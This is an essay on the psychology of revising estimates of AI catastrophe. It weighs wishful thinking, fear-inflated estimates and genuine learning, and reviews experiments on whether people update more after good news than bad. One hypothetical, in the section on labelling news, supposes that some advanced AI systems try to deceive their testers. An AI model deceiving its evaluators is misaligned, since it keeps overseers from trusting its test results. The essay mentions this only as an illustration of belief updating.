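The evidence that safety work lowers estimates is indirect. It consists of the control studies, which are mostly about how people compare themselves with others, and a finding by Menon and colleagues that people work harder towards an outcome they can control when they feel more optimistic than others about it. That finding suggests that optimism leads to effort, rather than the reverse. The evidence that safety work raises estimates is the gap of nearly two points between safety researchers and the other groups in Field's survey,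 but selection could explain most of that gap.

People without control may also be drawn to gloomy beliefs. *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* pools 55 studies and finds that simple, structured explanations appeal somewhat more to people who lose control (a correlation of 0.25). It argues that this can extend to explanations with unpleasant implications. "We are certainly doomed" and "it's all hype" are both simple explanations, so on this account a bystander who feels helpless about AI might move to either extreme. If they then joined a campaign, they could move back towards the middle.

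Ruth can at least check the order of events. If her estimate was still 20% when she joined the group in April, something she learned or felt there may have lowered it. If it had already fallen to 14%, the campaign can't explain most of the fall, and her growing hope may be why she joined.

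## Rival readings of a lowered AI catastrophe estimate

Suppose Ruth announces that her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen from 20% to 12%. Someone will probably reply that AI frightened her and she has found a way to stop thinking about it. Another person will reply that fear produced the 20% and she is only now thinking clearly. A third will ask what she has learned since her earlier estimate. People who argue about AI risk respond to one another in all three ways, and they seldom have much data on why an estimate changed.

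### Finding reasons not to be afraid

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* argues at length that a wish for reassurance leads people to dismiss warnings about AI. PauseAI campaigns for a pause in AI development, and it wrote the guide partly to help its supporters be more convincing. It says the idea that AI could kill everyone contradicts beliefs that most people rely on, such as that sensible people are in charge and that their children will grow old. This is uncomfortable, so people look for other explanations for scientists' warnings, such as that the scientists want attention, that AI companies are using them to advertise, or that they belong to a cult. PauseAI grants that these stories are simple and fit some of the facts, but thinks people accept them mainly because "they are comforting".

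The guide also cites behavior in disasters, claiming that about 80% of people show signs of normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual, and that around 1,000 people in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 shut down their computers or finished other office tasks before leaving. Normalcy bias may explain why someone never becomes alarmed about AI, but it doesn't explain why Ruth, who was already at 20% in January, lowered her estimate. PauseAI says that people usually begin with ridicule and disbelief, and become afraid only after thinking about the subject for a long time. If so, most estimates should rise with thought, and a fall needs another explanation.

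A person may lower her estimate of AI catastrophe because she doesn't want the responsibilities that a higher one would bring. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) writes that part of him resisted thinking about the danger because it might leave him with "moral responsibilities that I would rather avoid". He wondered how he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and wasn't making a big effort to reduce it. Long before, he had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. He eventually cut down on meat because of climate change, and then found that he cared more about animals.

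The meat example suggests that a belief becomes easier to hold once a person has already made the sacrifice it calls for. In the model where a belief lowers an engineer's self-respect by b, cutting down on meat reduced b for Gowers, and his concern for animals grew. But with AI risk, Gowers was avoiding a high estimate rather than lowering one he already held, and he has since started reading about the subject and joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute. His account is good evidence that people avoid the topic, but weaker evidence that they talk themselves down from an estimate of 20%.

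People can also lower their estimates of AI catastrophe after keeping quiet about it. If Ruth leaves AI out of a speech to other dentists because she is afraid of looking foolish, she may feel slightly dishonest, and deciding that the risk wasn't worth mentioning would be a relief.

### Recovering from an estimate that was too high

Another reading is that the earlier, higher estimate was the mistake. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post by a long-standing member who writes as Valentine, suggests that many people who expect doom carry a fear from infancy that has nothing to do with AI. In this account, they can't recognise it as an old fear, so they experience it as a fact about the world and attach it to AI. When such people meet, they confirm one another's alarm. This feels a little like being heard but comforts no one, so the alarm grows. Valentine doesn't think the danger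 is imaginary, but argues that frightened people may be unable to judge its true size.

Valentine offers no data about anyone's infancy and admits being unsure that any of this is happening. Critics of the post find it implausible that so many accomplished researchers share a childhood injury that distorts their judgment of AI but not their other work, where they can check their judgment against results.

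The part of the explanation about group influence is easier to believe. In *Cutting AI safety down to size*, someone who had switched into AI safety writes that people who think about AI capabilities every day easily become "more and more scared and convinced that doom is almost certain". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to the cause in this community. They are computer scientists who think the community is alarmist, so they aren't neutral either.

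Other motives could raise an estimate. If AI may end the world, people who are good at mathematics and programming become unusually important, which is pleasant for them to believe. Someone who has spent two years warning her friends would find it embarrassing to be wrong. Expecting catastrophe also gives people an excuse not to save for retirement.

Anchoring, or staying too close to the first number that comes to mind, can have the same effect as a motive without being one. People usually state probabilities as whole percentages, so a sceptic who finds the whole story far-fetched might still say 1% because "one in ten million" hardly occurs to them. Anchoring does little to explain why Ruth said 20% rather than 12% in January, unless 20% was the first figure she heard.

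If Ruth discovers that fear has been inflating her estimate, she should discount the arguments that fear made persuasive and return to whatever she would have thought without them. That estimate needn't be close to zero, because a danger can be real even when fear has led someone to exaggerate it.

Valentine proposes that if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, with catastrophe always just around the corner, people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. A reader objected that most people he knows who expect powerful AI soon think it will most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037, and that a quiet 2028 would be unsurprising on about 80% of the recorded predictions. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20%, and thinks that if one is coming, there is a one-in-five chance it will have shown itself by January 2028. If nothing has happened by then, Bayes'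 rule lowers her estimate to about 17%. A much larger drop would need another explanation, and Valentine would say it is that the spell has broken.

### Learning something new

The simplest explanation of a lower estimate is that the person came across a fact or an argument that lowered it. This is more plausible if people disagree about AI mainly over beliefs that facts and arguments can change. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined whether they do by analysing what guests said about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show, between April 2018 and March 2026.

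Several language models broke each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models then compared the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones, about 9,200 pairs, and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two speakers resolved a different disagreement.

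On average, 40% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts and 11% were about values. Present facts made up 39% of the premises, so they produced only about half the disputes their share would suggest. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether well-behaved AI systems could make the failures of bad ones recoverable. Someone who switched from Yampolskiy's view on both questions to LeCun's would lower her estimate a great deal without caring any less about human survival.

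Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, so the extraction step seems reliable. But Koçak and colleagues studied differences between people, not changes of mind, and, more importantly here, they make no claim about why anyone holds a premise. If a wish influenced Ruth's 36% for the safety test, an analyst reading her argument would still classify the result under causes. The podcast study therefore shows that learning could explain much of a lowered estimate, but wishful thinking could explain just as much.

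The learning account also needs evidence strong enough to justify the drop. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists reasons for lowering p(doom) from 5% to 1%. A reader replied that it wasn't clear why these reasons added up to such a large fall. By Bayes' rule, the combined evidence has to be about 5.2 times as likely if AI ends well as if it ends in catastrophe. Nearly three independent results as strong as Ruth's safety test would be enough, so the revision isn't outlandish. But reasons on a list like this are rarely independent, and the post says the calculation for one of them, the cost of AI infrastructure, still needs to be done.

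### A motive for every estimate

One can usually reverse psychological explanations of this kind. For example, a career in AI research can explain either a high or a low estimate of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI researchers will overestimate it, because a belief that AI can change the world drew many of them to the field. PauseAI, citing Bengio, argues that they will underestimate it, because nobody likes to admit that their work is dangerous. One could apply both explanations to nuclear weapons or climate change with little alteration.

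A story that fits a fall in Ruth's estimate and a rise equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing it should not change anyone's mind about her. Readers of Valentine's post complained of Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are wrong.

Both camps can also treat an objection as a symptom of the objector's emotions. PauseAI tells its supporters that people who call AI safety a cult may be reacting out of fear and denial. Valentine expects people who are worried about AI to reject an emotional explanation of their worry, because it seems to make the real problem less urgent.

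Each side looks mainly for the other's errors. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, which grew out of a 2018 draft on AI safety research, lists biases that lead people to neglect the danger. It treats overestimation as a separate problem that did not seem to be holding AI back, since researchers were well funded and optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside underestimation in a footnote, arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who want governments to restrict AI. Both reasons are defensible given the writers' aims, but neither shows which bias is larger.

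The objection works against careless uses of the explanation, but I don't think it can show that motives are absent. A person may have motives both to raise the estimate and to lower it, and which are stronger is an empirical question.

 

Many people who fear AI also love technology and would be delighted to learn that it was safe, so for them the pull towards a lower estimate may well be stronger. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by a former researcher on bias in intelligence analysis, argues that bias compounds because it enters at several stages of thinking. A claim that bias changed someone's estimate can be tested if it states the direction and the circumstances beforehand. "Fear changed her estimate" would fit a rise or a fall. A prediction that her estimate will fall within a month of a frightening story, even if the story contains no good news, could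 turn out to be false.

### When the number itself is unreliable

A different objection is that p(doom) figures are too unreliable for a change in one to mean much. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers can count past car accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will handle it. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

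Good track records don't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. Ruth's figures are too high for this problem to apply. A couple of hundred comparable events, if there were any, would be enough to tell a 20% risk from a 12% one. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers using the trend in deaths caused by AI so far. That trend would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

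An estimate this uncertain can change even when the person's beliefs have not. Suppose Ruth thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2%, 12% or 46%. The average is 20%, which is the correct answer to "how probable is it?", and the middle value is 12%. If she gave the average in January and the middle value in June, her estimate fell by eight points but her beliefs stayed the same. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same ambiguity about what forecasters report when they are very unsure.

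Ruth might also have given different numbers because she was speaking to different people. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that people make predictions as small talk, to attract attention and to build a reputation, as well as to guide decisions. She could say 20% to campaigners and 12% to her dental nurse while believing much the same thing both times.

There are several replies. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let us track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. This works for nearby events more than for extinction, though the two may be connected. Harford describes a new project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a loss of a billion pounds. The smaller ones are observable and might tell us something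 about the larger. (Those forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%.)

In another reply, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggested that if nobody can justify an estimate of 20%, nobody can justify a confident "negligible" either. Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing about government policy, and they don't object to forecasting as an academic activity.

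People in the pattern experiments misread the vaguest images most, so the poor quality of the numbers is, if anything, a reason to study why they change. But it does limit what we can conclude from a single fall, and the fall may matter less than it seems. *Cutting AI safety down to size* says that a 5% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify trying to pause AI, and that differences above that level generally don't affect what anyone should do. On that view, Ruth should be writing to the same politicians in June as in January.

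### Testing whether relief changes belief

In the discussion below *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a reader suggested measuring how worried people feel with the PANAS, a standard questionnaire about positive and negative moods, or with heart rates from smartwatches. Researchers could then see whether people feel worse after they become convinced of AI risk and better after they stop believing in it. This would show a link between mood and belief, but not which one affects the other. The reader's more useful suggestion was to ask whether people who believe in the danger feel better after taking up a mental or physical health practice, and whether they become more likely to drop the belief.

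People who take up meditation have chosen to, and some of them may already have been tired of worrying about AI. Random assignment would deal with that. Researchers could recruit people who sleep badly and put the risk above 10%, treat half of them for insomnia at once and the rest six months later, and never mention AI during the treatment. The three accounts then make different predictions:

- If fear had inflated the estimates, the treated group's should fall further than the waiting group's.
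- If dread had been pushing the estimates down, treatment should raise them. In the simple model of dread, where Ruth settles 8 points below what the evidence supports, halving her dread would take her from 12% to 16%.
- If people only follow the evidence, the two groups should move together, because they see the same news.

The study needs the waiting group because some volunteers recruited for their high estimates will have been having an unusually high day, and they would tend to give lower estimates next time even without treatment. If individual changes typically vary by about 15 points, which is a guess, the study would need around 220 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a four-point difference.

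The affect heuristic also predicts lower estimates in people whose mood improves, so a fall in the treated group wouldn't confirm Valentine's story about infancy or groups. Fear might also raise some people's estimates and lower others', in which case the average would show no effect. Nobody seems to have run such a study. Valentine liked the idea but felt poorly suited to carry it out.

### When estimates should fall, and in whom

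Without that experiment, one can still compare the circumstances in which each account expects a fall.

| | Reassurance | Correction | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Soon after a fright, or when the belief starts to demand sacrifices | When fear subsides for reasons unrelated to AI | Soon after a particular result or argument |
| In whom | People for whom the belief is costly and the evidence vague | People deep in worried groups, whose estimates exceed those of outsiders who know the same arguments | Anyone who meets the evidence and interprets it the same way, worried or not |
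| After what | Bad news as well as good | A break, new friends, or a feared date that passes quietly | Good news, with rises after bad news |
| What else changes | She reads less about the danger | Her other fears may ease too | The premise in question moves, and unrelated ones stay put |

Some events fit more than one reading. When a feared date passes without incident, people get a little evidence that the risk is lower, but they also feel relief, and only the size of the drop in their estimates helps to distinguish the two effects. If Ruth's estimate falls after she stops seeing her campaigning friends, she may have escaped their alarm, or she may have stopped hearing the bad news they used to pass on.

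If she joined the campaign in April, the correction account is harder to defend, because three months among worried people should have raised her estimate. The reassurance account is also harder to defend, because she had just taken on the obligations that Gowers was trying to avoid. The learning account fits if she can name the premise that changed, such as her view of how willing ministers are to act. In that case, her estimate should go back up if ministers stop returning the group's calls.

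## Do people learn more from good news than from bad?

If Ruth lowers her estimate when ministers return the campaign's calls, she should raise it just as readily when they stop. Some psychologists think most people don't do this. Their experiments seem to show selective updating, in which people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Someone who updated this way would grow calmer over the years even if the good and bad news were evenly mixed. Other psychologists argue that the experiments could produce the same results even if no participant were biased.

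### The belief-update task

The dispute began with Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*. Nineteen volunteers each lay in a brain scanner at University College London and were shown the names of 80 misfortunes, such as car theft and Parkinson's disease, one at a time. They estimated the chance that each would happen to them, then saw the base rate, the average chance for people in similar circumstances. In a second session immediately afterwards, they estimated their own chances again.

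Suppose a participant puts her chance of cancer at 40% and learns that the average is 30%. In the task, this counts as good news. If she then answers 31%, she has moved 9 points towards the average. If she had started at 10%, the same 30% would count as bad news, and if she then answered 14%, she would have moved only 4 points.

Fifteen of the 19 volunteers revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. Sharot and her colleagues also measured how closely people's revisions followed the gap between their estimates and the base rates. When the gap was 10 points wider, people revised by about 7 points more after good news and about 3 points more after bad news (slopes of 0.72 and 0.33). All 19 had a steeper slope for good news.

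Several ordinary explanations did not account for the difference. People remembered the good and bad figures equally well. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how upsetting, familiar or common the events were. On half the trials people estimated the chance that the event would not happen, so a general difficulty with large or small numbers couldn't explain the result either.

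The scans showed that activity in part of the right frontal cortex followed the size of bad surprises less closely in people who scored high on an optimism questionnaire. The result doesn't help settle the dispute, because the analysis assumes that whatever the task labels bad news really was bad news for the volunteer. If the labels are wrong, the analysis of the scans is wrong too. For this reason, Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* called the brain data from such studies "uninterpretable".

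### How an unbiased person can look optimistic

In *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) criticized how the task labels news as good or bad. The task compares the base rate with a person's estimate of her own risk. But a base rate is about the average person, so whether it is good or bad news depends on what she thought the average was.

A man might think that 20% of people get a certain disease but put his own risk at 10%, because he has none of the habits that lead to it. If he then learns that the true average is 15%, this is good news. The disease is rarer than he thought, so he should lower his estimate of his own risk.

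Bayes' rule gives the size of the fall. His own odds are the average odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which here measures how common people like him are among those who get the disease, compared with those who don't:

own odds = average odds × likelihood ratio

The average odds were 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and his own were 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111, so his likelihood ratio is 0.111 / 0.25 = 0.444. The new average odds are 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176. Multiplying these by 0.444 gives odds of 0.078, which is a probability of about 7.3%.

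A man said 10% and then learned that the figure was 15%. Under the task's scoring, this is bad news and should make him raise his estimate. He lowered it to 7.3%, so he scores −2.7 for learning from bad news, although he reasoned perfectly.

Other people who follow Bayes' rule exactly can also get misleading scores:

| Person | Guess at the average | First estimate of own risk | True average | Own risk by Bayes' rule | The task's label | The task's score |
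|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with healthy habits | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7.3% | Bad news | −2.7 |
| Man with the same habits who thinks the disease is very common | 50% | 30.8% | 30% | 16.0% | Good news | +14.8 |
| Woman with a family history of the disease | 20% | 30% | 25% | 36.4% | Good news | −6.4 |

The two men make the group look optimistic. One lowers the average score for bad news, and the other raises the average for good news with a 14.8-point revision to a figure that differs from his own estimate by less than a point. The woman has the opposite effect. So whether the task shows a false bias depends on whether more people think they are safer or less safe than average.

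Arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Ruth expects 20% of advanced AI systems to try to deceive their testers, then reads that 15% did, and her estimate of catastrophe falls. The report gave her a reason to worry less, but a friend who had expected no deception may think she brushed off alarming news.

### Asking people what they thought the average was

An obvious remedy is to ask for the person's guess at the average before showing her the true one. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, report that people still learned more from good news about themselves under other definitions of good news. (Beliefs about the population are a different matter, because people's prior beliefs could account for that asymmetry.)

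Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied directly to Shah's group in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, saying that the task mislabels only a small number of trials. The number may depend on the events used. In a later study of theirs with everyday events, about a quarter of the trials they analysed could have belonged in the other category.

They also object to a simulation by Shah's group in which perfectly rational agents produced an optimistic pattern. Of its 52 simulated people, 93% had likelihood ratios below 1, like the men in the table. Garrett and Sharot found an average ratio of 1.12 among 32 real participants, a difference from 1 that could easily be due to chance. The artefact disappears if everybody's ratio is close to 1.

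However, the average ratio can be above 1 even when most people think they are safer than other people. If two people have ratios of 0.5 and a third has a ratio of 3, the average is 1.33. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge this possibility.

*Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, 2017), an independent test, found such a mixture. The average ratio was about 1.55, but 56% of the ratios were below 1. On average, people put their own risk 6 or 7 points below their guess at the average person's. The condition required for the artefact was therefore present, though weaker than in the simulation.

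This study also avoided the labelling problem. Its 27 participants gave both estimates for each of 80 misfortunes, and the researchers counted news as good if the base rate was lower than the participant had guessed. All the earlier answers stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. Participants changed their estimates by an average of 7.5 points after good news and 6.5 after bad news.

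Under Bayes' rule, people would have revised their estimates by 11.0 points after good news and 12.0 after bad, so their actual revisions were 3.5 and 5.5 points too small. A model in which people made only part of the revision that the rule required, about 68% after good news and 54% after bad, fitted the answers better than one in which everyone followed the rule.

A simpler model fitted better still:

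revision = learning rate × surprise × (1 − distance from average)

The surprise is the gap between the guessed and true averages. The distance runs from 0, for someone who thinks her risk is average, to 1, for someone who thinks it is as far from average as the scale allows. The learning rate was 0.81 for good news and 0.69 for bad. The man who guessed an average of 20% and learned that it was 15% had a surprise of 5 points and a distance of 0.53. This was good news, so the model predicts that he will lower his estimate of his own risk by 1.9 points, from 10% to 8.1%.

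This is better evidence of selective updating than the original experiment provided, but Kuzmanovic and Rigoux made up the base rates to control the size of the surprises. The invented figures averaged 34% when the news was good and 59% when it was bad, and 60% of the participants said afterwards that some of the figures had looked odd. Participants may have discounted the bad news because they found it hard to believe that 59% of people like them would suffer a particular misfortune, which would be a sensible reason to discount it.

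Kuzmanovic and Rigoux think differences in certainty should cancel out because they assigned events to good and bad news at random. Random assignment balances the events, but it doesn't make a figure that is too high as believable as one that is too low. They didn't ask people how much they trusted each figure, and they suggest that future studies should.

### News about pleasant events

Shah's group also tested pleasant events, for which a high base rate is good news. True optimists should be quick to believe that a pleasant event is more likely than they thought. But if the task itself creates the asymmetry, people should seem pessimistic, because the arithmetic that exaggerates downward revisions would now exaggerate their response to bad news. Shah's group found this apparent pessimism.

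Garrett and Sharot blame the choice of events. Reliable statistics for pleasant events are scarce, so Shah's group made some up. The group also asked about events such as attending a friend's birthday party, which nearly everyone expects to do at some point. Someone who has already answered 99% has little room to raise the estimate after good news.

A second problem is that most of the base rates in two of Shah's experiments were low. If the true rate is 10%, a guess can be at most 10 points too low, but it can be 50 or more points too high. People who guessed too high therefore tend to have larger errors and make larger revisions. This makes them look eager to accept good news when the event is a misfortune, and bad news when it is a pleasant event.

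To check this, Garrett and Sharot had a computer make random first guesses and then move each one a random distance towards the base rate. With the base rates from Shah's experiments, all 1,000 simulated experiments showed a spurious bias, optimistic for misfortunes and pessimistic for pleasant events. With base rates balanced around the middle of the scale, only 5% showed a bias, the rate expected by chance.

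The other three experiments in *A Pessimistic View* used a different method, with a similar result. According to *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events* (Marks and Baines, 2017), the researchers generated each false base rate by adding or subtracting 17% to 40% of the participant's own estimate. Someone who answered 80% could therefore get a much bigger surprise than someone who answered 10%. Across the experiments, bad news about pleasant events differed from people's estimates by an average of 13.6 points, while good news differed by 7.3.

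In this defence, Garrett and Sharot concede part of the criticism, that the task can make unbiased people look biased. They disagree with Shah's group about whether the original version does this. That version used base rates between 10% and 70%, and participants were told the range was 3% to 77%, which left them about as much room to guess too high as too low.

Both pairs of defenders then ran their own experiments. Garrett and Sharot surveyed 227 people to find out how often ordinary things had happened to them in the past four weeks, such as laughing at a joke or arguing with a relative. They used the answers as base rates for another 142 people, who estimated their chances for the next four weeks. Marks and Baines kept most of Shah's design but shifted each false base rate by 3 to 25 points, whatever the person's estimate. The table shows the average number of points by which people changed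 their estimates, along with Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's results.

| Study | People | Events | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzmanovic and Rigoux | 27 | Misfortunes over a lifetime | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Garrett and Sharot | 142 | Unpleasant events in the next month | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Garrett and Sharot | 142 | Pleasant events in the next month | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Marks and Baines | 51 | Unpleasant events over a lifetime | 7.7 | 3.9 |
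| Marks and Baines | 51 | Pleasant events over a lifetime | 5.1 | 4.6 |

Nobody in these experiments showed the pessimism about pleasant events that Shah's group had found on average, so that result probably came from unequal surprises. But the optimistic pattern for pleasant events is small, and in Marks and Baines it was statistically significant only before they controlled for the size of the surprises and for how familiar and pleasant the events were.

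Neither experiment answers the objection about labels, because both compared the base rate with people's estimates of their own risk. The man with healthy habits would still have counted as refusing to learn. For unpleasant events, the two experiments found gaps of about 4 points, while Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, who used the better labels, found a gap of 1 point. Other differences between the experiments may explain some of this discrepancy, but we would expect to see it if mislabelling had inflated the larger gaps.

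### Events that nobody minds

People don't usually hope for or fear a trip to buy laundry detergent. If they still revise their estimates of how likely such events are more in one direction than the other, hope and fear can't be the reason.

*Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports three preregistered studies with 300 people in total. People showed an apparent bias about neutral events, changing their estimates more when an event turned out to be less likely than they had thought. The same pattern in an experiment on misfortunes would have looked like optimism. The paper also reports "uninterpretable variability across samples and analytic techniques", meaning that the result appeared or disappeared depending on the group of people and the statistical method.

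Garrett and Sharot (2023) replied in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*. They re-examined the data, including a fourth experiment with 200 people that Burton's group had left out of its pooled results. With all 500 people included, one method found a clear bias (p = 0.001), and three others narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07). Garrett and Sharot treat the near misses as failures, but those results are weak evidence for a bias and hardly evidence that there was none.

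Their criticism of the main analysis is stronger. Each person answered many questions, but Burton's group used a statistical model that came too close to treating the answers as if they came from different people, which exaggerates how certain the result is. They chose it because a fuller model would not run properly on their data. The study also had only about seven neutral events per person in each direction. The base rates averaged around 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, which by Garrett and Sharot's argument would be enough to create a false bias.

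Garrett and Sharot then ran their own study with 100 people and 39 everyday events, and analysed only the events each person had rated as neutral. They limited the base rates to between 10% and 70% and centred them on 40%. People revised their estimates about equally far in both directions, even under the lenient model Garrett and Sharot had criticised. The slopes that Sharot and her colleagues had used in 2011 did not differ either.

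But on the same data, three more elaborate methods found a difference. Two showed people responding more to news that an event was more likely than they had thought, the reverse of what Burton's group had found. For example, people made 46% of the revision required by Bayes' rule when the event was less likely than they had thought, and 67% when it was more likely. The third method, which subtracts the actual revision from the Bayesian one instead of taking their ratio, gave the same result as Burton's group.

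The new study supports the original slopes but gives a reason to distrust the Bayesian measures. If those measures can show a bias in either direction for laundry detergent, a difference of a few points for cancer or car theft is hard to interpret. A better experiment would give the same people dreaded and neutral events with the same base rates and surprises, and look only at the difference between the two kinds of event. An article in Discover suggested that the two camps design a study together, which seems the most promising way to get a result both would accept.

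### Tests with money and known odds

Economists have avoided many of these difficulties by giving people evidence of known strength and paying them for accurate answers. The researchers know each person's belief before the news arrives, so they can use Bayes' rule to calculate what it should become, without guessing how that person interprets a base rate.

In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), Eil and Rao had participants estimate how they ranked within a group for intelligence or beauty, then told them whether they ranked above or below another member. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news. After bad news, their revisions were more erratic and depended less on the strength of the evidence. In a control task where rank was neither flattering nor unflattering, the direction of the news made no difference.

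In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius and colleagues gave people an IQ quiz and several hints about whether they had scored in the top half. Each hint had a 75% chance of being true, so someone who starts out 50% sure of being in the top half should move to 75% after a good hint and to 25% after a bad one. People adjusted their estimates too little after both kinds of hint, and even less after bad ones. In the IQ experiment described earlier, this asymmetry appeared only when people had just read that IQ matters.

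Barron's *Belief Updating* (2021) tested how people respond to good and bad news when their self-image isn't at stake. He told participants the starting probability of each of two states, let them win money depending on which was true, and gave them hints about which it was. On average, they followed Bayes' rule closely, and he found no asymmetry between good and bad news.

These results suggest that selective updating protects people's self-image more than their hopes for money. Ruth's self-image probably doesn't depend on whether AI causes a catastrophe, but an engineer's might, and so might a campaigner's if she has warned everyone she knows.

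Barron's result doesn't apply directly to AI, because nobody can tell Ruth that a report about AI has a 75% chance of being true. Known odds remove the confusion about labels, but they also remove the vagueness that wishful thinking seems to need. In the Engelmann experiments, the threat of losing money did bias people's judgments, most of all when the patterns were hardest to see.

### How large a bias is left

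The evidence for selective updating is best for people's estimates of their own risk of misfortune. Several experiments have found that people revise these estimates more after news the task labels as good than after news it labels as bad. Some of the original gap may be an artefact of the labels, but a smaller gap remains when researchers label the news by what people expected. The size of the gap relative to Bayes' rule is less certain, because Shah's group got inconsistent results on that point and the Bayesian measures behave strangely with neutral events. A separate analysis, *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision*, found that people generally revise too little.

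Under-reaction was also the larger error in Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's study. Participants made about 61% of the revision that Bayes' rule required. That share was 7 percentage points higher for good news and 7 points lower for bad news.

In Ruth's case, the safety test had a 60% chance of lowering her estimate from 20% to 12% and a 40% chance of raising it to 32%. If she made 68% of the required revision after a pass, her estimate would fall to 14.6%. If she made 54% of it after a failure, her estimate would rise to 26.5%. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is 19.3%, so each test would on average lower her estimate by about 0.7 points more than it should. At that rate, her estimate would fall eight points after about a dozen tests.

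With the 2011 slopes of 0.72 and 0.33 in place of those shares, she would lose about 1.9 points per test, and four or five tests would be enough. Those slopes don't measure shares of a Bayesian revision, so this is only a rough upper guess. Both calculations also use numbers from studies of risks like car theft and cancer, and people may respond differently to news about a danger to everyone.

On either set of numbers, selective updating can't explain why Ruth reached 12% after a single good result. People in these experiments underreact even to good news, so a typical participant would have stopped above 12%. If Ruth updates selectively, it will show in how she responds to a failed test. She could check by writing down, before each result, what she expects and how far each outcome should move her. This would also keep her from being misled by a friend who calls news good or bad based on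 his own expectations.

Ruth's mood might matter too. Garrett and Sharot excluded 56 of their 200 recruits in 2017 because a questionnaire suggested depression, and Marks and Baines excluded 9 of 60. Sharot and her colleagues cite earlier evidence that mildly depressed people estimate their futures without the usual optimism. If that is right, these exclusions made the measured bias larger than it would have been in the full samples, and Ruth may have taken in bad news about AI more fully in January, when she was lying awake, than in June.

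## Does fear strengthen wishful thinking or suppress it?

Experiments on fear have found opposite effects. When Engelmann and colleagues gave people a reason to dread one of two patterns, people tended to mistake it for the harmless one. If fear generally works like this, the people most frightened of AI are also the most likely to lower their estimates through wishful thinking. But in other experiments, people learned more from good news than from bad when they were calm, and fear removed this bias. On that evidence, Ruth was least prone to wishful thinking in January, when she was lying awake, and became more prone to it as she calmed down.

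### Waiting to give a speech

In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) made people anxious about something unrelated to the risks they were about to judge. They told 19 people at University College London that they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic at the end of the session, filmed and judged by a panel of staff. These participants could see the chairs and tables set up in the next room. They then had 30 seconds to try six hard maths problems. The other 16 people expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge, and got six easy problems. Nobody had to give the speech, because the researchers used the prospect of it to keep participants anxious throughout the task.

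The threat manipulation worked on most measures. Self-reported anxiety rose more in the threatened group, as did skin conductance, a standard sign of bodily arousal that goes up when people sweat slightly. The result for the stress hormone cortisol was less clear. It fell over the session in the calm group, as it usually does when people get used to a laboratory, and stayed about level in the threatened group.

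Everyone then did the belief-update task with 40 misfortunes, such as burglary and card fraud. Garrett and colleagues calculated how closely the size of each person's revisions followed the size of that person's errors, separately for good and bad news. This score measures the consistency of the revisions rather than their size, so someone who always moved exactly a tenth of the way towards the true figure would get a perfect score.

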